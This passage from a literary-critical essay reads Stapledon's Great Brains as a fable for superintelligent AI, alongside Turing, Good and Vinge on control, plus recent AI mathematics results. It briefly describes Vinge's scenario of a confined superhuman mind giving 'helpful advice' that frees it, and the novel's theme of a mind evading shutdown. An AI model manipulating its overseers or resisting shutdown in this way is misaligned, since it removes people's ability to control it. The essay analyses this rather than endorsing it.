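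Most people who write about AI risk assume that the makers want to stay in control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning in which Turing makes this assumption. He imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but expected people to feel greatly humbled even then. In Stapledon's novel, published twenty-one years earlier, the Third Men have the same idea and plan to cut the Brains' cables. The plan would have worked, but the attendants revered the Brains and refused to carry it out. I. J. Good also foresaw such feelings, and wrote that people would fear, respect and perhaps even love ultraintelligent machines.

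The party that proposed the super-brain, by contrast, meant to hand over all human affairs. Good shared some of its hopes. He opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, because he thought people could not think well enough to deal with war, pollution and the nuclear arms race. But he said the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition the party did not set. Good's long-time assistant told Barrat in an interview that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

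Vinge doubts that any condition could hold, and two of his arguments have parallels in the novel. He says that a superhuman mind shut in a house, with only slow contact with its masters, could gradually give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free. The first Great Brain cannot leave his turret, but he offers such brilliant solutions to social problems that people bring the government to him. Vinge also argues that laws against building superhuman minds would only ensure that someone else built them first. In the novel, most of the community rejects the super-brain, and a small group of the governors builds it in secret. Vinge's builders would be seeking a competitive advantage, however, while the governors act on a belief about what man ought to become.

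### Bulk of brain and the mathematics of 2026

Boyarkina argues that if AI amounts to a "mere bulk of brains", Stapledon's lesson applies to it, and the deeper intellectual problems require something more. By this she means greater cognitive power and all the other aspects of being human. She added in 2025 that AI had not reached even that stage, since it could not completely replace a human brain.

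Events since then count heavily against one version of this claim. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published by djbinder on LessWrong in December 2026, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top hundred, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which might need more searching than insight, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

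AI has also produced new ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. If "deeper intellectual problems" means the hardest ones experts have been able to state, a mind can evidently solve many of them without a body or a family.

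An AI that settles a hundred famous conjectures matches the Great Brains at the height of their success. They too were superb at such problems, but they complained that none of their solutions threw light on "the essential nature of things", and the AI's success does not refute that complaint.

The two kinds of achievement also differ in how anyone could recognise them. A computer can check a proof line by line, but no one in the novel says what ultimate understanding would consist of or how a mind would know it had reached it. The Great Brains judge themselves infinitely far from it because they have a feeling of enigma, which another mind with the same knowledge might not have. Boyarkina's claim therefore fails if it is about hard problems, and nobody yet knows how to test it if it is about ultimate understanding.

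Another reason to be careful about using AI to test Stapledon's argument is that the Great Brains had little access to human values until they studied their captives, whereas language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about love, art, grief and bodily pleasure. Whether or not a model cares about these things, its success in mathematics cannot show what an intellect could do without any exposure to them.

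### The objection from hindsight

A sceptic could say that Crossley and Boyarkina found AI in the episode because they wrote when people were constantly talking about it. The novel's reception gives this some support. In 1995 the giant brains reminded Clarke of people watching television. Two years earlier, Vinge, who knew Stapledon's fiction, did not mention them when writing about superhuman minds, even though he listed biological improvement of the human intellect as one of four routes to the singularity. If the episode were obviously about superintelligence, he would have been likely to notice.

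The objection works against the claim that Stapledon foresaw AI, since he described no thinking machine and said his purpose was to create a myth about what people in 1930 admired. It has less force against the claim that the story's structure applies to AI. A fable about a greedy dog can apply to a banker even if its author had never heard of banks, provided that the greed leads to the loss in the same way. The makers of the Great Brains specify what a mind should be able to do but neglect what it should care about. The mind pursues its own aim, and it depends on people for its upkeep until it acquires workers who cannot refuse. Engineers could repeat each of these steps with computers and robots instead of nerve tissue.

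A structural similarity can help people notice a possibility, but it isn't evidence of how probable that possibility is. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point on their website using the example of H. G. Wells, who described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel. He had the general idea right, but his bombs burned for days instead of exploding all at once. Stapledon could likewise choose whatever details his story needed, and he decided that the attendants would refuse to cut the cables and that the controlled servants would be ready at the last moment. Engineers would have to study a real system to learn whether people could shut it down in time.
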